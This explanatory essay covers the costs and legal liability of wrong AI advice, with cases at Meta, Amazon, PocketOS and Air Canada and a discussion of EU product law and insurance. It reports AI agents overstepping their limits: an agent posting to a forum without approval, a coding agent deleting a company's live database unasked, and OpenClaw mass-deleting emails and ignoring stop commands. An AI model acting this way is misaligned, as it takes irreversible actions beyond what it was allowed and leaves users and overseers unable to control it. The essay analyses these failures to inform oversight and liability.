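Surveys can reach companies whose mistakes never became public. In a 2026 survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI, 56% said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading, according to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*. Twenty-six percent reported financial losses, and 24% reported reputational damage.

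ITPro does not say whether those two figures are shares of everyone surveyed or only of the leaders who had made such a decision. If they cover only those leaders, they equal about 15% and 13% of everyone surveyed. ITPro also reports that 84% had seen at least one harmful result of inaccurate AI output. If that is a share of everyone, GWI must have asked more than the 56% about consequences, which would suggest that the two figures are shares of everyone too.

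All of these figures are self-reported. "Reputational damage" could mean one annoyed customer or the loss of a major client, and leaders may not know about customers who left without complaining. GWI also has an interest in the result, because it sells consumer data as a sounder basis for decisions.

The 56% is a share of people, so it is weak evidence of how often AI advice fails. If a leader makes 82 major decisions with AI and has a 1% chance of relying on a wrong insight in each, the chance of doing so at least once is 56%. With only eight decisions, the chance per decision would have to be nearly 10% to give the same result.

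In a separate survey by the software company GoTo and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, about a quarter of IT leaders said AI mistakes had affected customers, clients and profits (Tech.co's *A Quarter of IT Leaders Say AI Mistakes Have Impacted Their Business*). That is close to GWI's 26%, but the surveys had different respondents and questions, and neither figure shows how much money was lost or whether decisions made without AI would have gone better.

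## Operational failures after AI advice at Meta and Amazon

Wrong advice about a computer system can do damage as soon as an engineer follows it, whereas a false footnote in a consultant's report does little damage until a reader notices it. The operational harms can include a website that stops taking orders, staff gaining access to files they have no right to see, or the loss of records a business needs to serve its customers. In March 2026, Meta and Amazon each acknowledged an incident in which an engineer had acted on wrong advice from an AI tool.

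### A wrong answer on Meta's internal forum

The Meta incident began when an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. According to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, a software engineer then used an AI agent to analyse the question. An agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as write text. The agent, an in-house tool similar to the open-source OpenClaw, posted its answer on the forum without approval.

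The AI agent's answer was wrong. According to The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026), the employee who had asked the question followed the advice, and engineers could then see large amounts of company and user data without authorisation. The exposure lasted nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*.

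Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. Amazon uses the same label for its highest level.

NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* quotes Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton as saying that "no user data was mishandled". The company also said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Both statements can be true even though the data were exposed. But Meta has not disclosed how much data was involved or how many engineers could see it, so outsiders can't judge how much harm was possible.

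Clayton added that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing "other checks". That is probably right, although it also suits Meta to blame one person's mistake. A footer identified the answer as a bot's, and the employee's own reply showed that he or she knew this, but the label did not help the reader judge whether the advice was correct.

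The agent also removed an earlier chance to catch the error. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer who ran it, that engineer might have noticed the mistake before posting. Suppose two people each independently accept 60% of wrong answers. Then 36% of wrong answers get through when both people must approve them, compared with 60% when only the second person sees them.

Nik Kairinos, whose company RAIDS AI sells AI safety software, said the agent needed no special access of its own. "It just needed a human to trust its output," he told ITPro. The size of the loss depended on what the engineer was permitted to change. The same advice would have had no effect if given to someone who could only read the forum. Someone asking a routine question may also not realise how much is at stake, because the question can look just as trivial when the change affects the data of millions of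 users as when it affects one test file.

### Which Amazon outages involved AI

Amazon's shopping website and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, both had outages in this period. The Financial Times reported that AI tools had contributed to outages at both, and Amazon disputes much of that reporting.

| Outage | What the press reported | What Amazon said |
|---|---|---|
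| AWS, October 2025 | A 15-hour outage that disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and others | A bug in automation software caused it |
| AWS, December 2025 | A 13-hour outage after the AI coding tool Kiro made changes by itself | An employee had set up access controls wrongly, and one service in one region was affected |
| AWS, a second event | AI tools contributed to it | No such event affected AWS |
| Shopping website, March 2026 | Four serious incidents in a week, after a series linked to AI-assisted changes | One incident involved an AI tool, whose inaccurate advice an engineer followed |

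The October outage was the most disruptive of the AWS events. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon attributed the October outage to a bug in automation software. Such software need not involve AI, and nothing in Amazon's explanation suggests that an engineer had followed AI advice.

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about who or what was responsible for the December outage. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* describes the newspaper's claim that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it deleted and re-created the environment. Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The accounts are partly compatible, since an AI tool may have taken a harmful step that was possible only because someone had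 given it too much access. If the newspaper is right, the agent acted directly rather than giving advice that a person could accept or reject.

The March incidents include the only Amazon outage known to have begun with inaccurate AI advice. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of the week's four incidents lasted six hours and shut shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices. Amazon said publicly that an AI tool had inferred the advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that none of the incidents involved code written by AI. It did not say whether the advice led to the six-hour outage or a much smaller one, so nobody outside the company can estimate the harm it caused.

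Amazon also said that the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed an engineer's error to spread further than it should have. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, mocks the distinction between AI advice and AI-written code, but the distinction matters for fixing the problem, since testing new code won't catch bad advice about how to run a system. Weak limits on the engineer's change explain the size of the damage, but Amazon's explanation leaves out the AI advice that made the error more likely.

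The outdated wiki also shows why a check has to be independent of the AI's source. An engineer who compared the AI's answer with the wiki would have found that they agreed. He could have caught the error only by testing the change, asking someone who knew the system, or noticing the page's age. Someone who reads the page directly can see when it was last edited, but an AI summary may leave out the date.

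It is uncertain whether AI contributed to the other incidents. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an Amazon meeting's briefing note, which listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a "trend of incidents". Roytburg adds that the trend went back to the third quarter and that, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the note, the reference to AI was removed before the meeting.

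The note is good evidence that some managers suspected a connection, since they wrote it before the public dispute began, but it is weaker evidence that AI caused the outages. Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders wanted 80% weekly use of Kiro. If engineers make 80% of all changes with AI help, about 80% of the faulty changes will involve AI even if AI doesn't affect the error rate. To show that AI raises the rate, Amazon would have to compare faults per 1,000 changes with and without it, and it has published no such figures.

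The claim may have been deleted because the author decided it was wrong, or because somebody found it embarrassing. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, which could have left fewer people to notice mistakes, though there is no public evidence that it did.

### How far a fault spreads and how long it lasts

The operational stakes of a change depend largely on how many systems or people it reaches, how soon someone notices a fault, and whether anyone can reverse it. Engineers often call the reach of a change its "blast radius", a phrase that also appears in Amazon's briefing note.

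An outage's reach can matter more than its duration. The AWS interruption in December reportedly lasted 13 hours, but Amazon says that it affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The six-hour outage on the shopping website affected millions of customers, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*.

A broken checkout gets noticed quickly because sales stop. Staff can have access to data they shouldn't see without anything breaking, so an exposure like Meta's could easily last longer. It is also only partly reversible, because Meta could close the access after two hours, but staff would still know anything they had already read.

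A staged release limits the harm by giving a change to a small share of users first. Suppose an online shop takes $1 million in orders an hour, and an engineer follows AI advice that breaks the checkout. If the change goes to everyone, staff notice within half an hour. If it goes to 1% of shoppers, they take two and a half hours to notice, because fewer orders fail. The repair then takes half an hour, or five and a half hours if the change is hard to reverse.

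| Release | Repair time | Total time broken | Orders lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone at once | Half an hour | 1 hour | $1 million |
| To everyone at once | Five and a half hours | 6 hours | $6 million |
| To 1% first | Half an hour | 3 hours | $30,000 |
| To 1% first | Five and a half hours | 8 hours | $80,000 |

Staging cuts the loss by at least 97%, although the fault lasts longer. The saving would be smaller in practice because some faults appear only when everyone uses the new version. If a fifth of faults are like this and the repair is quick, a faulty change released in stages causes an average loss of $224,000 (80% of $30,000 plus 20% of $1 million), which is $776,000 less than with an immediate release.

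Staging also delays every good change. If one change in 200 is faulty, staging saves an average of $3,880 per change, so a three-hour wait is worthwhile as long as delay costs less than about $1,293 an hour. Most improvements to a website can wait that long, but a repair during a total outage can't, because limiting a correct fix to 1% of shoppers for three hours would cost nearly $3 million in further lost orders. In such an emergency, holding back correct advice does more harm than following wrong advice, at least when a bad fix could hardly make the outage worse.

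Some changes can't be rolled out in stages. An engineer can try a new checkout page on 1% of shoppers, but deleting a company's only database affects every customer at once, so protection has to come from a backup or a delay before the deletion takes effect.

### When an agent acts without asking

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles, lost its main database on 24 April 2026. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, a coding agent in the program Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live data while working on a task in a test environment. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and that nobody had asked for it.

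PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment system continued to bill them.

On 27 April, Crane announced that the hosting company, Railway, had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* describes 30 hours of chaos, but that is roughly how much time had passed when Crane wrote his post, and the full recovery came later. PocketOS and its clients therefore went through several days of disruption and emergency work, and without the recovery they could have lost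 three months of records.

Crane's account is detailed but one-sided. He blames Cursor and Railway and had already contacted lawyers. Railway has confirmed the deletion and the recovery. No one has published an estimate of what the disruption cost.

At Meta, an engineer could have prevented the harm by ignoring the AI's answer, but nobody at PocketOS had that choice when the agent deleted data. The company had already trusted the agent by letting it work where it could reach live data. When an agent can act alone, its wrong decisions take effect unless a technical limit blocks them.

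That doesn't mean a person should approve every step. Suppose 5% of an agent's proposed actions are wrong, and a human reviewer makes both kinds of mistake as often as the user in the first worked example.

| Per 1,000 proposed actions | Wrong actions carried out | Right actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each one | 30 | 95 |
| The agent acts alone | 50 | 0 |

The reviewer prevents 20 wrong actions and blocks 95 right ones. Approval therefore reduces total harm only if a wrong action does more than 4.75 times as much damage as blocking a right one. Wrongly deleting the only current copy of clients' bookings would easily do that much damage, but wrongly renaming a temporary file wouldn't. It makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

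The same kind of failure can do little damage when the agent has limited access. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety and alignment at Meta, said OpenClaw had begun deleting emails from her inbox in bulk, although she had told it to confirm before acting. The Tech Portal reports that the agent kept going despite her commands to stop, until she shut it down on her computer. It had access to one person's email, while the agent at PocketOS had access to the records of many businesses.

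AI agents may exceed their permissions fairly often. ITPro cites a study by SailPoint, which sells access-control software. In it, 39% of respondents said agents had accessed systems without authorisation, and 33% said agents had accessed inappropriate data. The figures are self-reported and don't show how often these events happened or whether they did any harm.

### New approval rules and what they cost

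After these incidents the companies reportedly made several changes, some of which Amazon denies.

| Reported change | How well established it is |
|---|---|
| AWS engineers need a colleague's review for access to live systems | Amazon announced it after the December outage |
| Junior and mid-level retail engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | The Financial Times reported it, and Amazon denies it |
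| For 90 days, changes to 335 critical retail systems need two reviews and written documentation | Business Insider reported it from internal documents |
| Railway's customers can undo any deletion for 48 hours | Railway announced it after the PocketOS deletion |

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes the disputed rule on senior approval, and NDTV describes the 90-day "code safety reset". Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements "for engineers working with AI tools". A rule that covers every change to a critical system, however the engineer produced it, could exist without contradicting that denial. It would also be easier to enforce, since a reviewer can't always tell whether an engineer took advice from an AI tool.

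The Tech Portal says that Meta revoked the unintended permissions and reviewed its procedures for deploying agents, but it gives no source.

None of the companies has published how much its new rules slow work down. Dave Treadwell, the Amazon executive in charge of the retail systems, called his approach "controlled friction", according to internal documents that CNBC obtained and Roytburg describes. Suppose that engineers change each of the 335 systems 10 times a week, and that two reviewers spend half an hour each on every change. Over 13 weeks, the reviews would take 43,550 hours, the full-time work of about 84 people. At $100 an hour, they would cost about $4.4 million.

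At the imaginary shop, preventing one six-hour outage would cover that cost, so the reviews could easily be worthwhile. But the delay may matter more than the reviewers' time. If each change waits a day for approval, thousands of correct repairs and improvements arrive a day late. Engineers may respond by combining many small changes into one large one, which needs fewer reviews but can do wider damage if it is wrong.

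The benefit depends on how many errors the reviewers catch, and a second reviewer who consults the same outdated wiki as the first adds almost nothing. Reviewers also need time to concentrate, and they may have less of it. Roytburg cites an ActivTrak analysis of 164,000 workers in which time for uninterrupted work fell by 9% after workers adopted AI tools.

There is no public evidence yet that the approval rules have reduced outages. A fall in Amazon's outages after March would be hard to interpret, because four serious incidents in one week is presumably unusual for the company, and the following weeks would probably have had fewer outages even without new rules. Comparing systems that adopted the reviews with similar ones that didn't would provide stronger evidence.

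Railway's change is easier to assess because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a mistake in advance. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains that customers could already undo deletions made through the company's website for 48 hours, and that they can now do the same for deletions made by a program. Crane alerted Railway within 10 minutes of discovering his loss, so he would have had time to restore the database himself. The change wouldn't help a customer who discovers a deletion three days later. It also wouldn't protect against an exposure like Meta's, where only a check before the change could have kept the data private.

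## Legal liability: Air Canada's chatbot and the European Union's rules

After a failure like the one at PocketOS, the people who lost money may go to court to get it back. A successful claim moves the loss to whoever the court finds responsible, but it doesn't undo the harm, and both sides spend time and legal fees on the case. Legal liability is therefore a loss in itself for a company that uses AI, and its size depends on both the kind and the amount of harm the wrong advice caused.

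### A wrong answer about a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the date on their ticket. But Air Canada refused claims made after a trip, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page that gave the correct rule.

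According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, Moffatt then bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto for C$794.98, and five days later a return ticket for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming it afterwards. Moffatt applied for the discount on 17 November. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

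The tribunal treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false or misleading statement that causes a loss to someone who relies on it. Moffatt had to prove five things.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page |
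| Air Canada was careless | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Relying on the answer was reasonable | A customer has no reason to know which part of a website is right |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the airline is responsible for everything on its website. The link to the correct page didn't help Air Canada, because the airline could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.

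The airline also relied on the terms of its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal a copy. A company that submits its contract might do better in a similar case.

Moffatt relied too much on the chatbot, but the tribunal did not consider this careless. The lawyers who cited invented cases also believed a chatbot, and judges penalised them because checking was part of their job. Relying on a chatbot's false answer can therefore give a customer a claim for compensation but expose a professional to a penalty.

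Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, or C$812.02 in total. The damages should have been C$20 higher because the decision misstates two amounts. The two tickets cost C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and the flight to Toronto would have cost C$464.23 at the reduced fare, not C$474.23.

The decision is well known but carries limited legal weight. Hedley's message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) treats it as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm note, points out that it isn't certain the chatbot used AI. Moffatt used it nearly three weeks before ChatGPT was released, so it may have returned a stored answer.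 The tribunal's reasoning would be the same either way, because Rivers saw no difference between a chatbot and an ordinary web page.

### The same answer to many customers

Losing the case cost Air Canada very little. It would have forgone the C$650.88 anyway if it had granted Moffatt the discount, so refusing cost it only another C$161.14 in interest and fees, plus its staff's time.

The sum matters more if many customers get the same answer. Suppose 10,000 people receive it, and 2,000 of them buy a ticket because of it and lose C$650.88 each. Together they lose about C$1.3 million. Most of them probably won't sue over C$650.88, especially if a decision takes almost 15 months from the first refund request, as Moffatt's did. If 2% of the 2,000 sue and win the same award as Moffatt, the airline pays about C$32,500.

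Suppose that a review of the chatbot's answers would cost C$20,000. An airline that expects to pay only the few customers who sue should commission the review if the chance that it prevents the error is at least 62%. If the airline had to compensate everyone affected, a 1.5% chance would be enough. A company that weighs the price of a review only against its likely legal costs will therefore review too little.

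A class action, in which one lawsuit covers many people with the same complaint, can close that gap. The legal cost of a repeated error may therefore stay low for a long time and then jump. A stored answer probably makes such a lawsuit easier, since every customer saw the same words. If a chatbot writes a new answer each time, customers may find it harder to show that they all relied on the same statement.

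Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* gives two examples of how quickly an error can reach many customers. Both come from Leeron Walter of Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software and so benefits from concern about such errors. At a large US retailer, badly written instructions caused a bot to email over 18,000 people within six hours, wrongly telling them about refunds and cancelled orders. At an electronics company, a similar mistake put a leading product on sale at an 85% discount for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it.

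If that product normally cost $1,000, honouring 700 orders would mean giving up $595,000. The company might not have to honour them, because many legal systems let a seller cancel a sale if the buyer must have realised the price was a mistake. An 85% discount looks much more like a mistake than a 90-day limit for refund claims does, so those customers would find it harder than Moffatt did to show that they reasonably believed what they saw.

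### Which losses count under EU product law

In the European Union, whether a victim has a claim can depend on the kind of loss. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, a rule called strict liability. The victim still has to show that the product was defective and the defect caused the harm. The revised directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

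Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including psychological harm that a doctor would recognise
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work

The directive's preamble states that pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or property damage, does not by itself give rise to a claim. Neither does discrimination or a breach of privacy. Reputational damage also falls outside the directive because it isn't on the list of covered harms. The next table applies these rules to several kinds of harm, as if each had happened in the EU.

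| What happened | Claim under the directive? | Where the victim may look instead |
|---|---|---|
| Defective software leads to a wrong dose that injures a patient | Yes | A negligence claim against the clinic |
| An AI tool destroys personal files on a home computer | Yes | The contract with the supplier |
| A passenger pays too much for a flight | No | A claim like Moffatt's, or consumer law |
| A company loses its customers' booking records | No | The contract with the supplier |
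| A flawed report damages a consultancy's reputation | No | The contract with the AI supplier |
| Police jail an innocent person after a face-recognition match | Not for the loss of freedom | A claim against the police, as in Detroit's $300,000 settlement |

Two people who lose the same amount can have different rights under the directive. If defective medical software injures a woman and she loses €20,000 in earnings, she can claim that money from the manufacturer. If her neighbour loses €20,000 by following a chatbot's investment tip, he can't use the directive and must find a claim under national law.

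It is also unclear how courts will treat advice. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The revised directive counts software, but not information, as a product, so a manufacturer could argue that a chatbot's harmful answer is just wrong information. A victim could reply that a chatbot that produces dangerous answers is defective software.

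The directive helps victims more when a professional trusted the software too readily. A manufacturer can't pay an injured patient less because the doctor should have noticed the error, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor afterwards. Carelessness by the patient can still reduce the payment.

The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, while the old rules still cover earlier products. Each EU country has to pass its own law by that date, and until it does, a victim generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts in a country that misses the deadline must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. National laws may differ on some points, such as whether a manufacturer must pay for a defect that nobody could have discovered when it sold the product.

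A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people whose losses fall outside product law by letting courts presume that an AI operator was at fault for many kinds of damage. The European Commission put it forward in 2022, and the EU abandoned it in 2025 (Mayrhofer, 2025, *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*). Claims for purely financial loss therefore still depend on national rules, which vary. Outside contracts, Mayrhofer explains, a German company is liable for harm done by its assistants, human or artificial, only if the company itself was at fault, for instance by supervising them badly, whereas French law is stricter.

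### What the AI Act requires before anyone is harmed

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before they do harm. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets detailed duties for uses it classes as high-risk. These include AI for certain police work, choosing job applicants, marking exams and assessing people's credit, as well as AI in products such as medical devices that already need an independent safety assessment. Most other AI systems face few duties or none.

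The European Union's rules classify AI systems by type of use, not by how much is at stake in a particular decision. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether the job is working a weekend shift or running a bank. A model for pricing homes isn't on the high-risk list, although Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars on homes it bought at prices set partly by models. An airline's chatbot would mainly have to tell customers that they were dealing with a machine, which would not have helped Moffatt.

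Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The amount of oversight must match the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The article also names automation bias, requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

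Being aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI may not be enough to resist it. The employee at Meta knew that a bot had written the advice and followed it anyway. Article 14 also has no matching clause on algorithm aversion. It protects the overseer's power to disregard the AI but includes no warning about using that power too often.

The Act is more specific about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt the police where it considers this requirement disproportionate. The rule should catch clear errors, but it gives less protection to an innocent person who closely resembles the culprit, because both checkers may be comparing the same two faces.

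An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The new product liability rules will therefore apply for almost a year before the first high-risk duties do.

Once the duties apply, a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower). The fine goes to the state rather than the victim, but the breach may help the victim in court, because the Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered.

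### How medical regulators grade the stakes

Medical device regulators have a finer scale. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published a grid that sorts medical software into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest). The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how far the software's output determines what happens next.

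| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives the next step in care | Software only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software that determines from a brain scan whether a stroke comes from a clot or a bleed, so that doctors can start treatment at once, belongs in category IV. The wrong treatment could kill the patient, and there is little time to check. The prompt that marks a suspicious area on a mammogram would probably fall in category III. Breast cancer can be fatal, but the prompt only leads to further examination, and radiologists make the decision. A regulator who considered cancer at the screening stage serious instead of critical would put the prompt in category II.

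The two sides of the grid roughly match two parts of the expected loss. The patient's condition affects how much harm a mistake does, and the software's role affects how likely a mistake is to reach the patient. The grid leaves out how often the software is wrong, which regulators have to examine separately.

It also assumes that people use the software as its maker intended. If tired radiologists start accepting every prompt without looking, the software is in effect making the diagnosis, and its impact is closer to category IV, though its official category hasn't changed.

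### Whether the developer or the user should pay

Economists disagree about who should pay when a professional follows wrong AI advice and a client is harmed. The professional is often the only person who can check a particular answer, while the developer is the one who can make the system more accurate. If only one of them pays, the other has less reason to take care.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this problem. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may harm a client. She can pay for advice from an AI system, but the system is sometimes unreliable, and its answer is then no better than a coin toss. She can also spend effort to find out whether a particular answer is unreliable.

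Suppose an operation earns a surgeon $10,000 but does $100,000 of harm to a patient who is unsuitable for it, as 30% of patients are. Each bad outcome also costs her $5,000 in damage to her reputation. The AI is reliable 80% of the time and no better than a coin toss otherwise, so it is right 90% of the time. When it recommends the operation, the chance of harm falls from 30% to about 4.5%.

About 15% of the AI's recommendations to operate are coin tosses. If the surgeon has to pay for the harm, she would lose an average of $21,500 by following one of them. A check that always identified them would therefore be worth about $3,260 to her per recommendation.

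If the developer pays instead, the surgeon risks only her reputation. Operating after a coin toss would then bring her an average of $8,500, assuming the developer still has to pay. She would operate whatever the check showed, so she has no reason to check unless a bad outcome would do more than about $33,300 of damage to her reputation.

On the other hand, the developer has no reason to spend money on accuracy unless it pays for errors. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that users should be liable only where getting them to check the AI's advice is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough not to need checking, they favour making the developer liable. The best rule could change as AI improves.

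They also consider a compromise in which the developer pays only if the user made a proper check. This gives both sides a reason to be careful and leaves fewer situations in which the user alone should pay. But a court would need to know whether the user checked, and a click on a confirmation button is weak evidence of that.

Some of the model's results are less intuitive:

- Making the developer liable can discourage experts from using AI. An expert may foresee that she won't bother to check it, and fear for her reputation.
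- Better technology can make things worse if it leads users to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile.
- If people become better at catching errors, the developer may invest less in preventing them.

The model assumes that users judge the risks correctly, but the experiments on film questions suggest that many people don't. People who overrate an AI system will check it less than the model predicts, even if they have to pay for its mistakes. That weakens the case for placing liability on users, at least when they are not experts.

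In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post. De Chiara and colleagues note that it is unclear whether this protection covers AI developers, because a language model learns from other people's text but produces any false statements itself.

In practice, contracts often settle who pays. Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2, who stresses that he isn't a lawyer, expects liability to fall mainly on companies that use AI rather than on their suppliers. He said in IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* that suppliers may ask customers to protect them against legal claims, and he advised customers to negotiate. Microsoft, by contrast, has pledged to protect paying customers who face copyright claims over what its AI produces. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract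 customers and commit the developer to preventing errors, because it will have to pay for them.

### Whom managers hold responsible

Many companies haven't decided who is responsible even among their own staff. *The Adaptive Advantage*, a survey report published in October 2026, asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should answer for a serious mistake by an AI system. Business Today's *AI budgets are rising, but costs are becoming a bigger problem* attributes the report to Wharton Human-AI Research and the consultancy GBK Collective. Entrepreneur gives the approximate results.

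| Who should answer for the mistake | Share of business leaders |
|---|---|
| The employee using the AI | About 25% |
| That employee's manager | About 25% |
| The company's risk team | About 25% |
| The AI supplier | About 10% |
| Not sure | About 10% |

Most of these leaders blamed someone inside the company, as the tribunal did in Moffatt's case. But a customer who sues doesn't need to know which employee was at fault, because the company usually pays. The disagreement matters more before an error, because if the employee, the manager and the risk team each think one of the others is responsible for checking the advice, it may reach the customer unchecked.

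*AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, reports that 48% of the managers surveyed let AI do work that a person must approve, and another 35% use it only for suggestions or drafts. The other 17% let it work on its own with monitoring or spot checks. More than four in five therefore rely on a person to catch mistakes, but the survey shows no agreement on who would be responsible for a mistake that person missed. According to the article, Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the survey report, said that when he asked senior leaders about responsibility, they most often replied that they had never thought about it.

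The way a company describes its AI can also affect whom its managers hold responsible for errors. In *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI*, Gaetano reports an experiment on managers whose organisations had given AI agents a formal place in their structure. Some learned that a document came from an "AI employee" and others that it came from an AI tool. The first group assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI. They also caught 16% fewer errors in the same document. The label doesn't change who is legally responsible, since a court can't collect damages from an AI system.

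### Ignoring correct advice

No well-known court decision makes anyone liable simply for ignoring correct AI advice. Moffatt's case, the fines for invented citations and the Detroit settlement all concern people who accepted wrong AI output or passed it on.

One reason is that professionals usually have to meet the standard of their profession, and few professions yet require the use of AI. A doctor who rejects a correct AI diagnosis and makes a wrong one may well be liable, but a court can treat this as an ordinary misdiagnosis without asking whether she should have trusted the software. The patient may also never learn that the AI was right.

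Older cases suggest that this could change. In 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court said that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The judge, Learned Hand, later wrote that people must take a precaution when it costs less than the possible harm multiplied by its probability. This rule is almost the same as the one for deciding when to verify AI advice, and it would apply equally to a company that ignored reliable warnings.

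Mayrhofer lists both algorithm aversion and automation bias among the risks that a company may have to reduce. Under German law, a company must take precautions that are possible and reasonable. Whether a precaution is reasonable depends partly on whether the added safety outweighs the effort. The duty could therefore include training staff not to dismiss a reliable system.

Records could make such claims easier to prove. In the German breast-screening study, radiologists rejected 1,156 prompts from the software. If a woman whose scan had triggered one of those prompts later turned out to have cancer, her lawyer could point to the rejection. That would not prove negligence, because many of the prompts were probably false alarms. But radiologists who feared such a lawsuit might start to accept every prompt, which would lead to more needless recalls.

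For now, a company has more legal reason to avoid over-reliance than under-reliance. The warning screens in the earlier example prevented some over-reliance but caused an even larger amount of under-reliance. A company that pays damages only for over-reliance would count them as an improvement, even though its customers would be worse off if both kinds of mistake do equal damage.

### How insurers treat AI losses

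Insurance spreads the cost of liability, but insurers disagree about how much AI risk to accept. Ordinary business policies often don't mention AI, so a loss may be covered because nothing excludes it. Some insurers want to end that uncertainty. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude claims related to AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

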